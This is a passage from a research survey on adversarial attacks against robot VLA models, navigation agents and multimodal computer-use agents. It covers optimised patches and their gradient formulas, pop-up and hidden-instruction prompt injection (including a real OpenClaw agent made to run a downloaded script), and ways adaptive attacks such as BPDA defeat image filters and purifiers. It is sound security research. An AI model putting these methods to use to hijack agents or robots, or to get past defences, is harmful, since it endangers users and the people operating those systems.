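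A patch of random noise nearly doubled OpenVLA's failure rate, so part of the damage comes from having any strange object in view. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra view helps. They also noticed that their patches looked like robot arms, and suspect that the encoders rely too heavily on the arm's appearance because it is in almost every training image. The three models differ in many other ways, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Xu and colleagues also pasted a separate patch into each camera's image, which an attacker could not do with a single printed patch.

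### One patch for several models

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, optimised a patch on OpenVLA and used it on models whose weights the attack never touched. Their method, UPA-RFAS, changes the surrogate's image features as much as possible and draws attention from the instruction's words to the patch. To explain why this should transfer, they assume that the victim's features are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's, with matrix $A$ and an error that changes by at most $\varepsilon_E$ when the patch appears. It follows that

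$$\|\Delta_{\text{victim}}\|_2 \ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\, \|\Delta_{\text{surrogate}}\|_2 - \varepsilon_E$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in features that the patch causes and $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector. A large change on the surrogate must therefore carry over, unless that factor is small or the error is large. In their data, a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the victim's features. That leaves enough unexplained for the bound to be empty in practice, and a change in features need not change the movement.

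In LIBERO, the effect depended heavily on how closely the victim was related to OpenVLA.

| Victim | Tasks completed, no patch | Tasks completed, with patch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 98.25% | 5.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per set of tasks | 97.00% | 43.50% |
| π0 | 92.00% | 86.00% |

Both versions of OpenVLA-OFT come from OpenVLA, while π0 has a different design and different training data. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak images also transferred only between closely related models. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later tested UPA-RFAS on π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs tokens. The robot failed in 26.0% of runs, compared with 20.8% when an ordinary picture replaced the patch.

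Their own attack, DURA, does not depend on a surrogate. The attacker sends the victim camera images and instructions and receives the movements it would make. DURA starts from a natural-looking picture and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce many slightly different versions. It then estimates the gradient from the victim's responses:

$$g \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (L_k - b)\, c\, \varepsilon_k$$

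where $\varepsilon_k$ is the random change in version $k$, $L_k$ is the resulting loss, $b$ is a reference value that reduces noise in the estimate, and $c$ is a constant set by the amount of randomness. Changes that raise the loss pull $g$ in their direction, and the attacker steps the opposite way. The image generator keeps the patch looking like an ordinary picture.

In LIBERO, π0-FAST failed every task under DURA, both when the attacker had its gradients and when the attacker could only query it. OpenVLA failed every task when the attacker had its gradients and 86.0% when the attacker could only query it. Without a patch, the failure rates were 14.5% for π0-FAST and 23.5% for OpenVLA. The π0 family's resistance to transferred patches therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can query the model freely. The default setting used about 200,000 queries per patch. A company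 could notice that many queries on its own servers, but not on a copy the attacker runs.

### Optimised instructions

Attackers can also use gradients to alter the user's instruction. *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (Jones et al., 2025) introduced the first such attack on VLA models, according to *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie et al., 2025). Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to find influential tokens and replaces them with others that serve the attacker better. Jones and colleagues also showed that instructions optimised on one model could work on another.

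Yan and colleagues ran GCG against OpenVLA in LIBERO as part of VLA-Fool, a collection of attacks on images and text. The robot failed in 79.2% of runs. The text attacks that Carlini and colleagues tried on a chat model were far less successful, but they had to make the model produce a particular phrase, and any wrong movement was enough for the attack on OpenVLA.

The gradient may have contributed little to this result. Adding a string of meaningless code to the instruction made the robot fail in 82.3% of runs, and scattering black and white specks over the image made it fail in 84.9%. Neither method uses gradients. Optimised patches caused failure in every run when placed on the robot's arm, but in only 75.4% when placed on an object in the scene. Yan and colleagues ran each task only five times and report no failure rate for unaltered inputs, though Xu and colleagues' figure of about 25%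 is a rough guide. VLA-Fool is stronger evidence that OpenVLA handles unusual inputs badly in general than that optimised text is especially dangerous.

### When does an error add up?

Suppose an attack shifts every sideways command by one bin, or 0.007 units, and that one unit means 5 cm of movement per step. The arm would drift 0.35 mm per step. LIBERO's time limits range from 220 steps for one set of short tasks to 520 for the long ones. Without camera feedback, the arm would end up 77 mm off course after 220 steps and 182 mm after 520, enough to miss a cup.

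With a camera, each new frame gives the model a chance to correct the error. Let $e_t$ be the sideways error after $t$ steps, $b$ the drift per step, and $k$ the share of the apparent error that the model corrects at each step. The attack may also move the apparent position of the cup by a distance $s$. Then

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k(e_t - s) + b, \qquad \text{which settles at} \qquad e = s + \frac{b}{k}$$

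If $k = 0.1$ and the cup appears in its true place, the drift of 0.35 mm per step leads to a lasting error of only 3.5 mm, and the gripper probably still closes around the cup. If the attack also makes the cup appear 40 mm to one side, the arm settles 43.5 mm from the real cup, and the feedback holds it there. If the attack stops the model from correcting at all ($k = 0$), the error grows as if there were no camera. The value of $k$ is assumed, so the formula only illustrates the mechanism, and a real arm may behave differently. Feedback also comes too late for some mistakes, such as dropping a glass.

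The attack in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the 2024 study, works on both parts of this sum. One loss moves the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction, which resembles a large $s$. The other bends the arm's path towards the direction $d_{u^*}$ that would make it curve most sharply:

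$$L_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{K}\sum_{n} d_{n,t}^2, \qquad L_{\text{traj}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{K} \cos\big(\hat{\text{Dir}}^{(t)}, d_{u^*}\big)$$

Here $d_{n,t}$ is how far attention for noun $n$ has moved in frame $t$, and $\hat{\text{Dir}}^{(t)}$ is the arm's direction under attack. The attacker sees only the first $K$ frames of a task and cannot change the patch after that.

When the attacker had 30 frames, OpenVLA failed in 81.0% of LIBERO runs on average, and Hume, a VLA model with a different design, failed in about 84%. Removing the attention loss from the attack lowered OpenVLA's failure rate to about 64%, and removing the path loss instead lowered it to 67%. With the same 30 frames, the three objectives from 2024 caused failure in only 55% to 59% of runs. Two of them had caused failure in about 97% of Xu and colleagues' runs, where the attacker could use many more images. The robot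 usually recovered from the small detours that the older direction attack caused. It also recovered more often in the set of short, tightly constrained tasks.

Failure rates from different studies are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. In this study, the robot failed 12.0% of the long tasks under one of the older attacks with only ten frames. Xu and colleagues measured a 48.1% failure rate for OpenVLA on the same tasks with no patch. A patch is unlikely to improve a robot that much, so the two teams probably used different model versions or counted failures differently.

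### Making the robot do something else

DURA gives some evidence that attackers can control a robot's behaviour. Han and colleagues measured the share of steps in which OpenVLA stood still, the behaviour the attacker had chosen. It rose from 25.0% without a patch to 82.0% with a patch made using the model's gradients, and to 67.3% when the attacker could only query the model. Freezing a robot arm could stop a production line, but standing still is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could choose.

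Ye and colleagues set a harder goal, which was to make the robot complete the attacker's task without changing the user's instruction. Earlier attacks of this kind took their target movements from recordings of the robot doing the attacker's task. But once the perturbation changes one movement, the arm reaches positions that are not in the recording, and the recorded movements no longer fit. In one scene, Ye and colleagues' perturbation matched the recorded movements less closely than three perturbations trained on recordings, but it was the only one of the four that succeeded when the robot ran.

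Their method, TRACO, runs the robot under the current perturbation and notes the positions it reaches. At those positions, it gives the same model the clean image and the attacker's instruction, and uses the resulting movements as new targets. It also finds the frontier, the last checkpoint up to which the attacked run has stayed close to a successful run of the attacker's task. The perturbation then minimises

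$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\bar\ell_{F}^{\,2} + \bar\ell_{P}^{\,2}\right]$$

where $\bar\ell_F$ is the average mismatch at the frontier and $\bar\ell_P$ the average at earlier checkpoints. One perturbation acts on every step, so an update that improves the grasp might spoil the approach, and the second term guards against that. Squaring gives more weight to whichever mismatch is larger.

On a real SO-101 arm, the robot picked up the attacker's object in 8 of 15 trials. This is much stronger evidence of control than a frozen arm, but the attacker must have the model's weights, run the robot or a good simulation of it many times, and make a new perturbation for each pair of tasks. The targets come from the victim model, so the attack can only redirect the robot to a task it can already do. The attack transferred between variants of one VLA model, InstructVLA, in at most 12% of cases.

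Navigation agents offer an easier route to control because each of their decisions has a larger effect. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, attacked HAMT, an agent that follows written directions through scanned buildings by moving from one fixed viewpoint to the next. They altered the surface of one piece of furniture, such as a sofa, and computed gradients through a differentiable renderer, a program that draws a 3D scene in a way that lets gradients pass through. The loss was

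$$-\sum_{t} \ln \pi_\theta\big(\hat v_t \mid I,\ \text{route so far},\ \text{views so far}\big)$$

where $I$ is the user's instruction, $\hat v_t$ is the next place on the attacker's route, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the agent goes there. The sofa had to work with instructions and routes that the attacker had not used during optimisation.

| What the agent did | Unaltered furniture | Altered furniture |
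|---|---|---|
| Stopped at once, shorter routes | 0.98% | 75.98% |
| Stopped at once, longer routes | 14.17% | 25.20% |
| Ended at the attacker's destination, shorter routes | 3.66% | 21.61% |
| Ended at the attacker's destination, longer routes | 5.51% | 20.47% |

Yang and colleagues think that training on longer routes made the agent less likely to stop early. Again, stopping the agent was easier than leading it somewhere, at least on the shorter routes. They ran everything in simulation and used only objects that filled a large part of the view. They allowed colour changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which are easy to see. They do not say whether the attack would work in a real building.

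### From the simulator to a real arm

In most LIBERO tests of patches, the researchers paste the patch straight into the camera image. A printed patch also has to survive the printer and the camera, besides changes in lighting and viewpoint. Patches have one advantage over faint perturbations here: there is no limit on how much each pixel can change, so they can use strong colours and large shapes that survive printing. The usual precaution, optimising over many simulated views of the patch, amounts to solving

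$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,T}\; L\big(x \oplus T(\delta)\big)$$

where $T$ distorts the patch before the program places it in the image $x$. Wang and colleagues used random rotation and shear in 2024, and Lu and colleagues added random positions. Neither set of distortions includes changes in lighting or printed colour, so the patch may or may not tolerate them.

Viewpoint strongly affects whether an attack succeeds. When Yang and colleagues optimised the furniture for a single viewpoint, the agent reached the attacker's destination in 4.1% of cases, compared with 19.1% when they used three. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) attaches the patch to objects in the task. It models perspective and the way nearer objects hide the patch, and keeps both consistent across two cameras, which EDPA did not. Camera noise seems to be a smaller obstacle, since DURA still caused failure in at least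 98% of runs when Han and colleagues added random noise to the simulated images.

Some results labelled "physical" come from simulation. Lu and colleagues apply the label to patches optimised on recordings of real robots and then tested on simulated LIBERO tasks, and Han and colleagues' main table follows a similar convention. In Lu and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT completed 40.25% of tasks with these patches, compared with 5.75% with patches made in simulation. They attribute the gap to clutter, blur and perspective in real scenes, and to the way a real arm's mechanics smooth out bad commands. But the comparison used no real arm, so the gap shows that a patch works worse on images unlike those used to make it, and does not measure the effect of printing or mechanics.

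Tests with real arms are few, and most are small.

| Study | Real-robot test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Patch in the camera's view | Failures rose by up to 43% |
| Lu and colleagues | Three tasks, three times, victim's weights not used | Every run failed |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Two tasks, 50 runs each with and without a patch | Success fell from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8% |
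| Han and colleagues | One task, number of runs not given | Arm froze while the patch was in view and resumed when it was gone |
| Ye and colleagues | 15 trials | Attacker's object picked up in 8 |

Of these tests, the 2026 one by Wang and colleagues is the most informative about how often a patch makes a robot fail. They printed an 18 cm square, stood it in the workspace facing an overhead camera, and ran OpenVLA on an industrial arm. The arm's success rate fell by 60 and 50 percentage points, and it failed about as often as in their simulations. They did not repeat the runs with an ordinary printed picture in the same place, so some of the drop may not be due to the patch's optimisation. In simulation, an ordinary picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 points in Han and colleagues' tests, and random noise raised it by 21 in Xu and colleagues'. The drop on the real arm was much larger,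 so an odd-looking object alone probably doesn't explain it.

LIBERO is therefore reasonable for checking whether a model has a weakness, but it is a poor guide to how often an attack would work in a particular room. Without an attack, OpenVLA-OFT completes about 98% of LIBERO tasks, in scenes much like those it trained on, while OpenVLA succeeded in only 58% and 72% of its attempts at the two real tasks. Since the printed patch always faced the camera, we also can't tell from its results how quickly the effect would fade if someone turned it or moved it further away. Lu and colleagues did move their patch between runs and the robot still failed, but nine runs are too few to estimate how often that would happen.

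## Why would an attacker use gradients when written instructions also work?

Nearly all the attacks described so far need the victim's weights, a similar open model or a very large number of queries. An attacker who writes an instruction on a web page may need none of these, and such instructions have worked on many commercial agents. An optimised image is probably worth the effort only when the attacker has the victim's weights and the page has to look normal.

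### Pop-ups, icons and visible text

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) tested agents built on five commercial models from 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each pop-up summarized the user's request and told the agent where to click. In OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, the agents clicked the pop-up in 92.7% of the actions they took while one was on the screen. In VisualWebArena, the figure was 73.1%.

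These figures count actions rather than tasks. Clicking the pop-up did nothing, and it could appear again at the next step, so one stuck agent could add many clicks to the total. The attacker also knew the user's request. When a language model had to infer the request from the screen, the average success rate fell to about 33%. Agents that used plain screenshots clicked a fake virus warning, which doesn't depend on the request, in 90.0% of their actions in OSWorld but only 1.1% in VisualWebArena. When the pop-up said to click "here" instead of giving coordinates, the rate for the plain-screenshot agents fell from 93.3% to 11.3%.

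Fake interface elements can mislead an agent without any written command. In April 2026, Yang, Jin and colleagues (*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*) pasted ordinary icons onto screenshots to draw clicks away from the correct button. A VLM suggested which icons to add and where, and a search kept the most distracting version and added more icons to it. They tested 19 models, nine of them in the main comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most robust of those nine, missed the correct element in about 22% of cases and clicked a planted icon in about 15%. When the icons were random, it missed in about 3%. Seven of the other models in the main comparison missed in 29% to 52% of cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed far more often, but it could handle only about a ninth of the screenshots even without an attack.

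An attack counted as successful if any of up to 15 altered screenshots caused a miss, and a real attacker may not get that many tries. The attacker also had to know which button was correct and be able to put icons next to it, which a seller on a shopping site usually can't do. Gradients may give better control over where the click lands. Ran and Zhao's white-box attack hit the attacker's chosen element more often, although it was tested on different models and altered the whole screen.

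*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim et al., 2025) measured whether visible instructions led to real harm, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. It tested eight agents on 306 cases built on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email service and Messenger. Three language models voted on whether each agent had completed the attacker's task. A browser agent using GPT-5 completed it in 96.5% of cases on the imitation Amazon and 50.0% on email. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in every Amazon case as a browser agent, but in only 31.7% when it ran in Anthropic's computer-use framework, which has its own protections. Those protections may not explain the whole gap, because the test cases differed between the two frameworks and the browser agents could also read the instruction in the page's code.

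Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of email cases when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but in only 17% when the user had asked for a summary. Written instructions, like the optimised product photos in Han and colleagues' tests, seem to work best when they ask for something close to what the agent is already doing.

### Do written attacks still work on newer models?

Simple written instructions work much less well than gradient-based attacks, but attackers can improve them without gradients. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai et al., September 2026) compared both kinds of attack on three commercial models. The user asked an ordinary question about a scanned document, and the attacker could change only the document's image. An attack succeeded if the model called the attacker's chosen tool with exactly the intended arguments.

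| Attack | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image optimised on four CLIP encoders | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Image optimised on three open VLMs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CoTTA, a recent feature-matching attack | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Plain instruction, in the style of *VPI-Bench* | 0% | 9% | 18% |
| Written text adapted to the victim | 47% | 47% | 85% |

The adapted text contained the beginning of the answer the attacker wanted and an instruction to start the reply with it. A language model repeatedly rewrote this text, using the victim model's replies as feedback. Without the rewriting, the attack succeeded in only 4% of cases on Claude and 6% on GPT-5.5.

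Larger perturbations would probably not have made the gradient attacks work, because the first two had no limit on how much they could change the image. However, the test was a poor fit for the CLIP attack, because it had to produce an exact tool call instead of changing what an object appears to be. The result confirms that commands rarely transfer, but it doesn't rule out that a transferred image could sway a choice between products.

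Adapting the text also took a lot of computation. Each attack could take up to 1,600 tries, and every try used the victim model, a model that wrote the text and a model that scored the result. The adapted text also worked less often when it was used on a different model or moved to a different document. Text adapted to Claude worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini, roughly half the rates for text adapted to those models. Text moved to another document with a different question worked in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini.

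Chen and colleagues also attacked OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their machines and connect to chat services. In a simulated version, the attacker tried to make the agent overwrite one of its settings files. Text messages alone succeeded in 32% of cases with Gemini and never with GPT-5.5. Adding an image that contained more text raised the rates to 100% with Gemini and 90% with GPT-5.5. The researchers then sent one message and one image to a real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran their script. The image contained readable words, so the attack required no access to the model's weights.

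### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Doubts that attackers would use gradients predate multimodal agents. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice use simple methods. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no case that involved gradients. They also examined roughly 9,000 web pages that had confused a security company's phishing detector in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike the detector's training data. When the researchers looked more closely at some of the others, they found tricks that had been known for decades.

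Apruzzese and colleagues base much of their argument on the point that an attacker will normally choose the working method that takes the least money and effort. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the teams that came first and third used only their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also complained that research papers count queries and computing time but leave out human work. Their conclusion on whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

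Others have made similar points since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument for systems that detect network intrusions, where outsiders have neither the weights nor an easy way to send queries. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) found that academics had carried out some supposedly real attacks without malice. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, concludes that the attacks researchers study do apply to systems in use, but that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they really do.

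Tests of written attacks can also overstate an attacker's chances. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a public contest, describes its results as an upper bound because contestants knew more about each agent's tools and conversation than most attackers would.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two other search services, and confirmed about 15,400 written instructions for AI systems on real websites. Most were crude, and 95% of the instructions came from 54 templates. Many were meant to protect content from AI crawlers or to make a model produce nonsense. About 1,000 promoted a product or other content, and only 13 were meant to steal data. In tests on 13 models, at most 8% of attempts succeeded.

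Google's researchers similarly found none of the advanced methods from recent research when they scanned billions of public web pages, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The prompt injections they found were mostly pranks and experiments, though malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have documented a real attacker using a gradient-optimised attack on a deployed agent. The closest published examples come from research such as *MIRAGE*, which tested optimised images on OpenClaw with an open Qwen model, using saved screenshots of web pages.

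The web scans are weak evidence that no gradient attacks exist, because they searched for text. Khodayari and colleagues matched pages against 3,963 phrases, which would never find a command hidden in the pixels of a photo. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google's scan also left out social media, one of the places where Aichberger and colleagues imagined an attacker posting a patch. Still, gradient attacks are probably rare. An attacker who can succeed with a written instruction has little reason to learn the harder method, and many of the most widely used agents run on models with secret weights.

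### What does an optimised image add?

The table compares the two approaches, using the evidence in this section and the earlier ones.

| | Written text, pop-ups and icons | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Often the user's request; for harder victims, many queries | The victim's weights, good surrogates or very many queries |
| Cost | From one sentence to 1,600 tries | Usually hundreds or thousands of optimisation steps |
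| Visibility | Readable, unless hidden in the page's code | Often faint in a photo; obvious on most robot patches |
| Reach across models | Icons carry over well, adapted text about half as well | False appearances often carry over, commands rarely |
| Control | Exact tool calls, even on some commercial models | Exact commands with the weights; mainly biased choices without them |

The main argument for optimised images is that they can look innocent. With a budget of 16/255, two neighbouring pixels can move apart by up to 32 brightness levels, an eighth of the full range. This may show as grain on a plain background but is easy to miss in a busy photo. Han and colleagues rely on the budget to keep the photo looking similar, and *MIRAGE* reports image-quality scores. Neither method shows whether a shopper or a site's moderators would notice something odd.

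Zhang and colleagues reply that visibility hardly matters when nobody is watching the agent. That is reasonable, but moderators or other customers may still report a listing that contains commands to AI systems. Attackers can also hide text. About 70% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. But an agent that works only from screenshots never receives that text, so an optimised image has an advantage against such an agent.

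An optimised image may also be harder to detect from the agent's behaviour. Han and colleagues counted how often agents chose the attacker's item when it had nothing to do with the user's request. This happened in 1.8% to 3.0% of decisions with their optimised images and 5.1% to 12.3% with written instructions. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that surrounding a written instruction with harmless text makes it less conspicuous but often weaker.

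A filter that searches a page's text can't find a command in a photo's pixels, so optimised images avoid such filters. Other attacks can too. Yang and colleagues' icons contain no command to find, and a text filter would miss words inside an image unless it first extracted them.

An attacker might also be able to pass off an optimised image as an accident, though this is less clear. A seller could blame faint grain on a camera or compression, but it would be hard to explain a written command that way. An investigator with access to the victim model could check by replacing the grain with random noise of the same strength. If the effect vanished, the pattern was probably deliberate. None of the studies here tested whether such an excuse would work.

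Finally, gradients might become more useful as models learn to ignore written commands. Yang and colleagues say that safety training and filters increasingly stop such commands, and the low success rates for plain instructions in the table of commercial models support this. On open models, Han and colleagues found that written instructions succeeded in 5% to 10% of cases, compared with 85% to 96% for optimised images on the same tasks. However, they optimised the images for each model, while the text followed a fixed template designed for attacks on web forms. When Chen and colleagues adapted written text to newer open models, it produced the exact tool call in 85% to 100% of cases. In these experiments, attackers have so far responded to better resistance to simple commands by improving their text as much as by using gradients.

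### Combining images and text

An attacker can use both gradients and written instructions. *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, April 2025) describes attacks on agents that wrote recipes and poems using the open models Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision. The attacker wanted the agents to do an unrelated job, such as editing a text. An earlier method that embedded the instruction only in an image's features succeeded in 0% of cases. A plain written instruction in a document or web page succeeded in 5.3% to 76.3% of cases, depending on the agent and the job.

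Their combined attack, CrossInject, raised this to between 8.3% and 97.0%. It kept the written instruction and altered the photo so its features resembled those of a picture of the attacker's task. The attacker computed this change on open encoders, without the victim's weights. CrossInject also used gradients on an open language model to find words to add to the user's command.

In tests on one of the jobs, success fell by 6 to 28 percentage points without the altered photo, and random noise of the same strength did not work as a substitute. So an image that can't deliver a command alone may still make a written one more effective, even when the attacker lacks the victim's weights. The 0% result applies only to the earlier method, since Aichberger and colleagues' patches delivered complete commands when the attacker had the weights.

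Someone who only posts a picture online could not carry out the full attack, because it also changes what the user types. The test on a small robot car has the same problem, because Wang and colleagues always gave the car the malicious instruction as if it came from the user. The car ignored a stop sign in 4 of 10 runs with the written instruction alone and in 9 of 10 with the full attack.

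## Do filters, detectors and warnings stop the attacks?

Developers can try to stop altered images without retraining the model by filtering each image before the model receives it, using a detector to look for signs of tampering, or instructing the model to be suspicious. These defences often stop attacks that were not designed to get past them, but they have usually failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Researchers have run few adaptive tests on agents that face altered images, so much of the evidence comes from image classifiers and text attacks.

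### Filtering the image

A filter is meant to destroy the perturbation in an image while keeping everything the agent needs. JPEG compression describes each small block of the image as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and a median filter replaces it with the neighbourhood's middle value. Both tend to cancel changes that alternate from one pixel to the next. Total-variation minimisation produces a smoother image that still resembles the original.

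Learned purification uses a neural network to remove the perturbation. A diffusion purifier first adds random noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses an image generator to remove the noise step by step. *CoDefend* (2025) trains a denoiser of this kind for VLMs on the assumption that perturbations have recognisable patterns.

Reducing the colour depth leaves fewer brightness levels, so that small changes may round away. But this removes less than it seems to. With 4 bits per colour there are 16 levels, 17 steps apart on the 0–255 scale. Suppose an attacker raises a pixel by 4 steps. If brightness values are spread evenly between the levels, the pixel moves up to the next level with a probability of 4/17, and then it rises by 17 steps. The average rise is

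$$\frac{4}{17} \times 17 = 4$$

so over thousands of pixels the attacker's push survives on average, with some noise added.

Jia and colleagues tested six filters against their transfer attack (IAU-FOA) and two earlier ones. They used 100 pairs of photos on each of six commercial models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. As in their other tests, an attack counted as successful if the caption similarity was at least 0.5.

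| Filter | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Colour depth cut to 4 bits | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend, a learned purifier | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a learned purifier | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

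Even with the strongest purifier, IAU-FOA worked almost as often as M-Attack-V2 did with no filter. The simple median filter did nearly as well as the best neural network. Jia and colleagues did not tune the attack to any of these filters, so the table covers only attackers who don't know that a filter is there. An attacker who does know could probably do better.

Filters had a much larger effect in Ran and Zhao's tests of white-box attacks that redirect clicks. The researchers compressed or blurred the altered screenshots, again without tuning the attack to the filters. They also filtered clean screenshots and measured how often each model clicked correctly.

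| Model and filter | Correct clicks, no attack | Attack makes the click miss | Attack hits its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, none | 84.20% | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG | 79.25% | 19.61% | 4.55% |
| OS-Atlas, blur | 80.82% | 20.92% | 3.12% |
| UGround, none | 88.29% | 72.93% | 62.67% |
| UGround, JPEG | 87.50% | 16.83% | 3.75% |
| UGround, blur | 87.66% | 13.09% | 2.25% |

The filter itself causes some of the remaining misses. JPEG compression alone made OS-Atlas fail at least 6% of the tasks it had previously got right, which could account for almost a third of the 19.61%.

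The two attacks probably differ so much because they rely on different kinds of pattern in the image. Ran and Zhao optimised each perturbation on a single model and screenshot, so it could depend on exact pixel values that a filter disturbs. A transfer attack has to work on several encoders at once, which favours broader patterns. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that perturbations optimised on CLIP models tend to contain faintly visible features, and suggested that this may be why they transfer so well. Such coarse features would also survive compression better than fine noise.

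Filters have not been shown to solve the white-box problem. An attacker with the model's weights is also best able to include the filter in the optimisation, and Ran and Zhao say their test does not establish robustness against such an attacker.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

A defence can make PGD fail without making the model more robust. This is called gradient masking. For example, if a filter rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Images that fool the model still exist, but PGD can't find them.

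Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described how to get around it. Let $g$ be the filter and $f$ the model, so that the defended system computes $f(g(x))$. A filter has to leave the image looking much the same, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

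In Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real filter, computes the model's gradient at the filtered image, and applies that gradient to the unfiltered image. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. If the filter changes the image substantially, the attacker can compute the gradient through any smooth function that behaves like the filter.

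Some defences add randomness instead, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random choice may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages over many:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[f(x; r)\big] \approx \frac{\nabla_x f(x; r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x; r_K)}{K}$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_K$ are the random choices in $K$ separate runs. This is the same idea as optimising a printed patch over many simulated views.

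Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. One of the six papers had tested JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, total-variation minimisation and two other filters, and reported that the strongest kept a classifier's accuracy above 60% under attack. Athalye and colleagues cut that accuracy to 0% and made the classifier produce the attacker's chosen label every time. Accuracy with PixelDefend, a learned purifier, fell from a reported 46% to 9%. Another paper had described a stronger attack on its random-resizing defence as "computationally impossible", but an attack that averaged over the random changes reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The partly broken defence was a purifier for handwritten digits, which the attack beat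 in 45% of cases.

They also list signs that a test has missed the real weakness. One is that attacks without the model's gradients beat attacks that use them. Another is that a much larger perturbation budget doesn't make attacks much more successful. Paredes La Torre's shopping experiment showed the first sign, when photos optimised on CLIP encoders fooled both models more often than PGD did.

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also ran an adaptive attack on it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 recent defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using existing techniques. The original tests had often reused an attack built for an older defence, or optimised a loss that did not track whether the attack succeeded. A defence that passes an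 adaptive test may therefore still be vulnerable, because the attack may have been poorly designed.

All these results come from image classifiers. The methods should carry over to VLMs, since a filter in front of a VLM blocks the gradient in the same way. For example, the image that Gu and colleagues spread between simulated agents withstood compression because they had optimised it to do so.

Researchers have also begun to test purifiers for VLMs against attacks of this kind. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the attacker runs the whole purifier, including the rule for when to stop adding noise. The attacker uses BPDA for the gradient and averages over three random runs. To save computing time, the test used only 100 images per dataset and 50 optimisation steps. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000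 steps, as many as each attack needed. A purifier that withstands the short test could therefore still fail a longer one.

### Detectors and false alarms

A detector flags images that show signs of tampering, without changing them. Since most detectors are neural networks, an attacker can optimise an image to fool the detector and the model together. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) adapts PGD so that progress against either one does not undo progress against the other.

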